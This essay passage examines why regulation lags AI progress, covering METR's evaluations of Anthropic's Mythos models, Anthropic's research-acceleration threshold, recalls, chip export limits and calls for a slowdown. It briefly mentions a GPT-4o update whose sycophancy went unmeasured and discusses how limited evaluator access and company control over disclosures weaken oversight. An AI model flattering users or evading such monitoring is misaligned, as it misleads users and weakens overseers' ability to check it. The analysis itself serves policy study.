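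In February 2020, the FDA authorised a product with such a plan, Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress wrote the arrangement into law in December 2022.

Suppose a maker needs one month to develop and test an update, and the regulator needs three months to review it. A maker that waits for each review before starting the next update can complete three cycles a year. If the regulator approves a plan for the updates in advance, the maker can complete twelve, and the regulator still decides which tests each version must pass.

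A plan can cover only changes that the maker foresees. Caption Guidance does one job, so its maker can list the likely improvements and measure each one. When a developer retrains a general chat model, thousands of unrelated answers may change. A regulator could require every new version to pass a fixed set of tests, but the GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's tests, which didn't measure sycophancy. The regulator would also rely on the maker to run the tests properly and report the results honestly.

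### Repairs after release

A regulator can also use fast distribution to repair products that people already own. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The company sent the fix over the air. In April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate.

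For AI models, the argument for tolerating some faults at release is that developers can correct them within days. That argument has to take account of how many people use the model in the meantime:

harmful uses before repair = uses per day × share of uses that cause harm × days until repair

Suppose 100,000 cars with a faulty part each make two trips a day, and the repair takes a year. The cars make 73 million trips before the repair. Now suppose a chat service has a billion conversations a day, and its developer takes five days to fix a fault. The service has 5 billion conversations in that time. If the same share of trips and conversations went wrong, the chat service would cause about 68 times as many harmful events, even though its developer fixed the fault 73 times as fast.

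The example shows the value of a gradual release. If the developer had first given the new version to 1% of users and found the fault during that trial, the fault would have affected 50 million conversations instead of 5 billion. The example doesn't show that chat models are more dangerous than cars, because a harmful car trip is usually much worse than a harmful conversation.

Developers don't always find faults quickly, and a one-day repair is of limited use when the fault has gone unnoticed for months. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of the same name, the gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. The disclosure led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical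 and biological weapons.

Some releases can't be reversed. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta could improve later versions, but it couldn't remove or change the copies that people already had. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can still change or withdraw it, unless someone steals the weights. Open release lets outside researchers study a model and sometimes repair its faults, but it also means that a regulator can't rely on a recall.

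### Tests that go out of date

A regulator could inspect a factory once a year if its machines changed little in that time, but Anthropic's Mythos models change too quickly for yearly inspections. METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. Anthropic published its own safety document for Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about 10 weeks after that.

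METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) included 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had solved, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

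METR's test suite had too few long tasks to measure even an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, precisely. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR therefore declined to give precise time horizons above 16 hours.

Longer tests are expensive to build. If an evaluator pays three experts to attempt each 16-hour task, 50 tasks take 2,400 hours of work, or 60 working weeks for one person. If time horizons double every four months, the evaluator will need tasks ten times as long after about 13 months, and the experts' work will cost ten times as much unless the evaluator finds a cheaper way to estimate difficulty. This is one reason Kinniment and colleagues can report both faster progress and more difficulty in measuring it.

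Outside evaluators also have limited access. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and they didn't change their conclusions, but readers had to trust an evaluator whose work the company could have blocked.

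Incident reports can reveal what tests miss, because they come from actual use. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, and the company revised the software in its 950 cars.

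In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. A reporting rule works only if regulators can check what companies tell them. They could check this crash because there was video and an injured person. If an AI system gives slightly biased advice to thousands of people, there may be no single event that anyone would think to report.

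### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

AI companies have also written rules for themselves that take effect when a model or a trend reaches a stated level. A company can revise such a rule much faster than a legislature can revise a law. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a threshold for automated research that the company had revised since its previous report.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the earlier report for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. In that case, a threshold that applied only at full automation would come too late.

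*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can now meet Anthropic's threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

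The expected pace matters because measurements of pace lag behind changes in it. Suppose a company measures its pace as the average over the previous 12 months, and its true pace doubles overnight. The measured pace will be only 1.5 times the old one after six months, and will take a full year to double. By then the company may have trained several more models.

Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, though METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

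METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, because readers could take "less than two" to mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR objected more to the wording than to the conclusion. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by 15 July, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low.

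The company's public position then changed quickly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its filings for investors record the change:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already occurred in the past. This version also included a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold.
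- **10 November:** It said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Between the first two filings and the last, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that the company already appeared to have crossed the threshold. The day before the final filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's general direction.

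Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to meeting the threshold by recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. These measures could make fast research safer, but they don't slow it down. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

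This case is some evidence that company thresholds can work. Anthropic wrote down a specific threshold, let an outside evaluator examine its data, and then announced that it had met the threshold. A court or legislature would have been unlikely to act in the three months between the August report and the November filing.

This case also shows the limits of such thresholds. METR's estimate of the change in pace was too uncertain to show exactly when the factor passed 2. A company has an incentive to read uncertain evidence in its own favour, and Anthropic decided both how to interpret the evidence and how much of it to publish. Zinner notes that the final filing doesn't specify which future models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Anthropic could reduce the measurement problem by setting an earlier threshold, perhaps at 1.5, that would require it to increase monitoring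 while the evidence was still unclear.

### Rules with expiry dates

A legislature can write an expiry date into a law, so that the law lapses unless legislators renew it. This is useful when they expect to know more later. It also reduces the harm from a bad rule, which would otherwise stay in force until enough legislators agreed to repeal it.

In 2004, for example, the US Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for eight years from regulating passenger safety on private spacecraft, except in response to serious accidents or close calls. Congress wanted companies to gain experience before officials wrote detailed rules. It has since extended the ban several times, most recently to January 2028, by which time the ban will have lasted about 23 years.

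Legislators had reasons for the extensions, as few private spacecraft had carried passengers by 2012. But the case shows that legislators may renew a temporary rule because that is easier than deciding what should replace it. A useful rule can also lapse because a divided legislature fails to act. For AI, a date set two years ahead might also fall at the wrong time. Legislators could instead require a review when something measurable happens, such as a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a dangerous capability.

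### The case against early rules

Dickinson (2026) thinks innovation needs protection from hasty laws, the opposite of the usual worry about law and technology. He sees a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people admire a technology, then fear it, and then legislate. The resulting rules protect established companies, discourage experiments and become outdated. He would rely more on the common law, the general principles that judges apply and develop case by case.

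Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 fits his description well. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The rule made some sense for heavy steam engines on roads full of horses. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but didn't free light motor vehicles from the old limits until 1896, when German and French firms were already selling cars.

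General principles of liability avoid this problem. A judge can ask whether a company took reasonable care without knowing how many operations it used to train its model, so the principle still applies when the technology changes. Large AI companies can also afford to comply with detailed rules more easily than small ones can, which supports Dickinson's point about established companies.

However, courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and a lawsuit can take years. By the time a judge decides whether a model was defective, its developer may have replaced it ten times. The decision can still compensate the victim and warn other developers, but it comes too late to correct the product. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a harm so large that no company could pay for it. The argument against early rules is therefore stronger for common, limited harms, such as bad advice, than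 for rare catastrophes.

### Limits on chips

Some governments try to control AI through hardware. Chip factories take years to build, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so this part of the industry changes at a pace that regulators can follow. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border, unlike a file of model weights.

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower connections, which complied with the rules. One of these was the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The US government did not restrict these versions until October 2023, so even in hardware, a company redesigned its product faster than the government revised its rule.

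The formula for the drifting compute threshold also gives a rough estimate of how long chip limits can delay a capability. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer restricted to an eighth of the compute will reach that capability about two years late. Halving that developer's compute again adds only another eight months. Chip limits therefore delay a capability rather than prevent it, and the delay is shorter if algorithms improve faster.

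A two-year delay could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare. Limits on chips also reduce how many users a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run, which might slow its algorithmic progress. But a shortage gives developers a strong reason to find more efficient methods, and smugglers can profit from the difference in price.

### The case for slowing development

If oversight can't move faster, one option is to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that METR was then examining the company's data and finding that Anthropic's own pace had doubled.

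Critics can fairly call it inconsistent for AI companies to favor a slower race while continuing to compete in it, but one would expect this from companies that would all prefer to go slower and don't want to slow down alone. If Anthropic halved its pace and its competitors didn't, it would lose customers and influence, and the industry's most capable models would arrive almost as soon as before. This is the main argument for a slowdown that applies to every leading developer, by law or joint agreement.

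A slowdown helps because less progress happens while people prepare. Suppose evaluators need a year to build tests for the next generation of models. If the pace of AI progress doubles, models will advance as much in that year as they previously would have in two, and the tests may be too easy by the time they are finished. Halving the new pace would restore the original margin, but it would achieve much less if nobody built the tests.

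Mowshowitz, who thinks that continuing at this pace would probably lead to disaster, goes further than Amodei and writes that society could stop the leading laboratories or the laboratories could choose to stop. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators would then see the evidence that the company redacted, and they could keep commercially sensitive details from competitors. The subpoena would help them decide whether to slow AI development, though it wouldn't slow it directly.

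Scientists have paused their own research before. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes by combining DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, they agreed on safety precautions under which most of the work could resume, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Officials later relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than many had feared.

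Asilomar involved a small community, most of whose members depended on public grants, and no industry yet had billions of dollars at stake. In March 2023, an open letter made a similar request to AI developers, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but the leading companies did not pause.

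A pause in large training runs could also lead to a sudden jump when it ended. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold, developers could train with about nine times as much effective compute after a one-year pause as before it. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip purchases too, or by setting a slower pace instead of a complete stop. Delay would also make patients and businesses wait longer for useful systems.

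An agreement also needs rules that outsiders can check. Inspectors can find a gigawatt data centre, but they would struggle to detect a small team improving algorithms on ordinary servers. A slowdown triggered when AI doubles the pace of research would need an agreed definition of AI-driven self-improvement, which Lorica calls an unsettled question for regulators. Someone outside the companies would also have to measure that pace, using the kind of data that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public.
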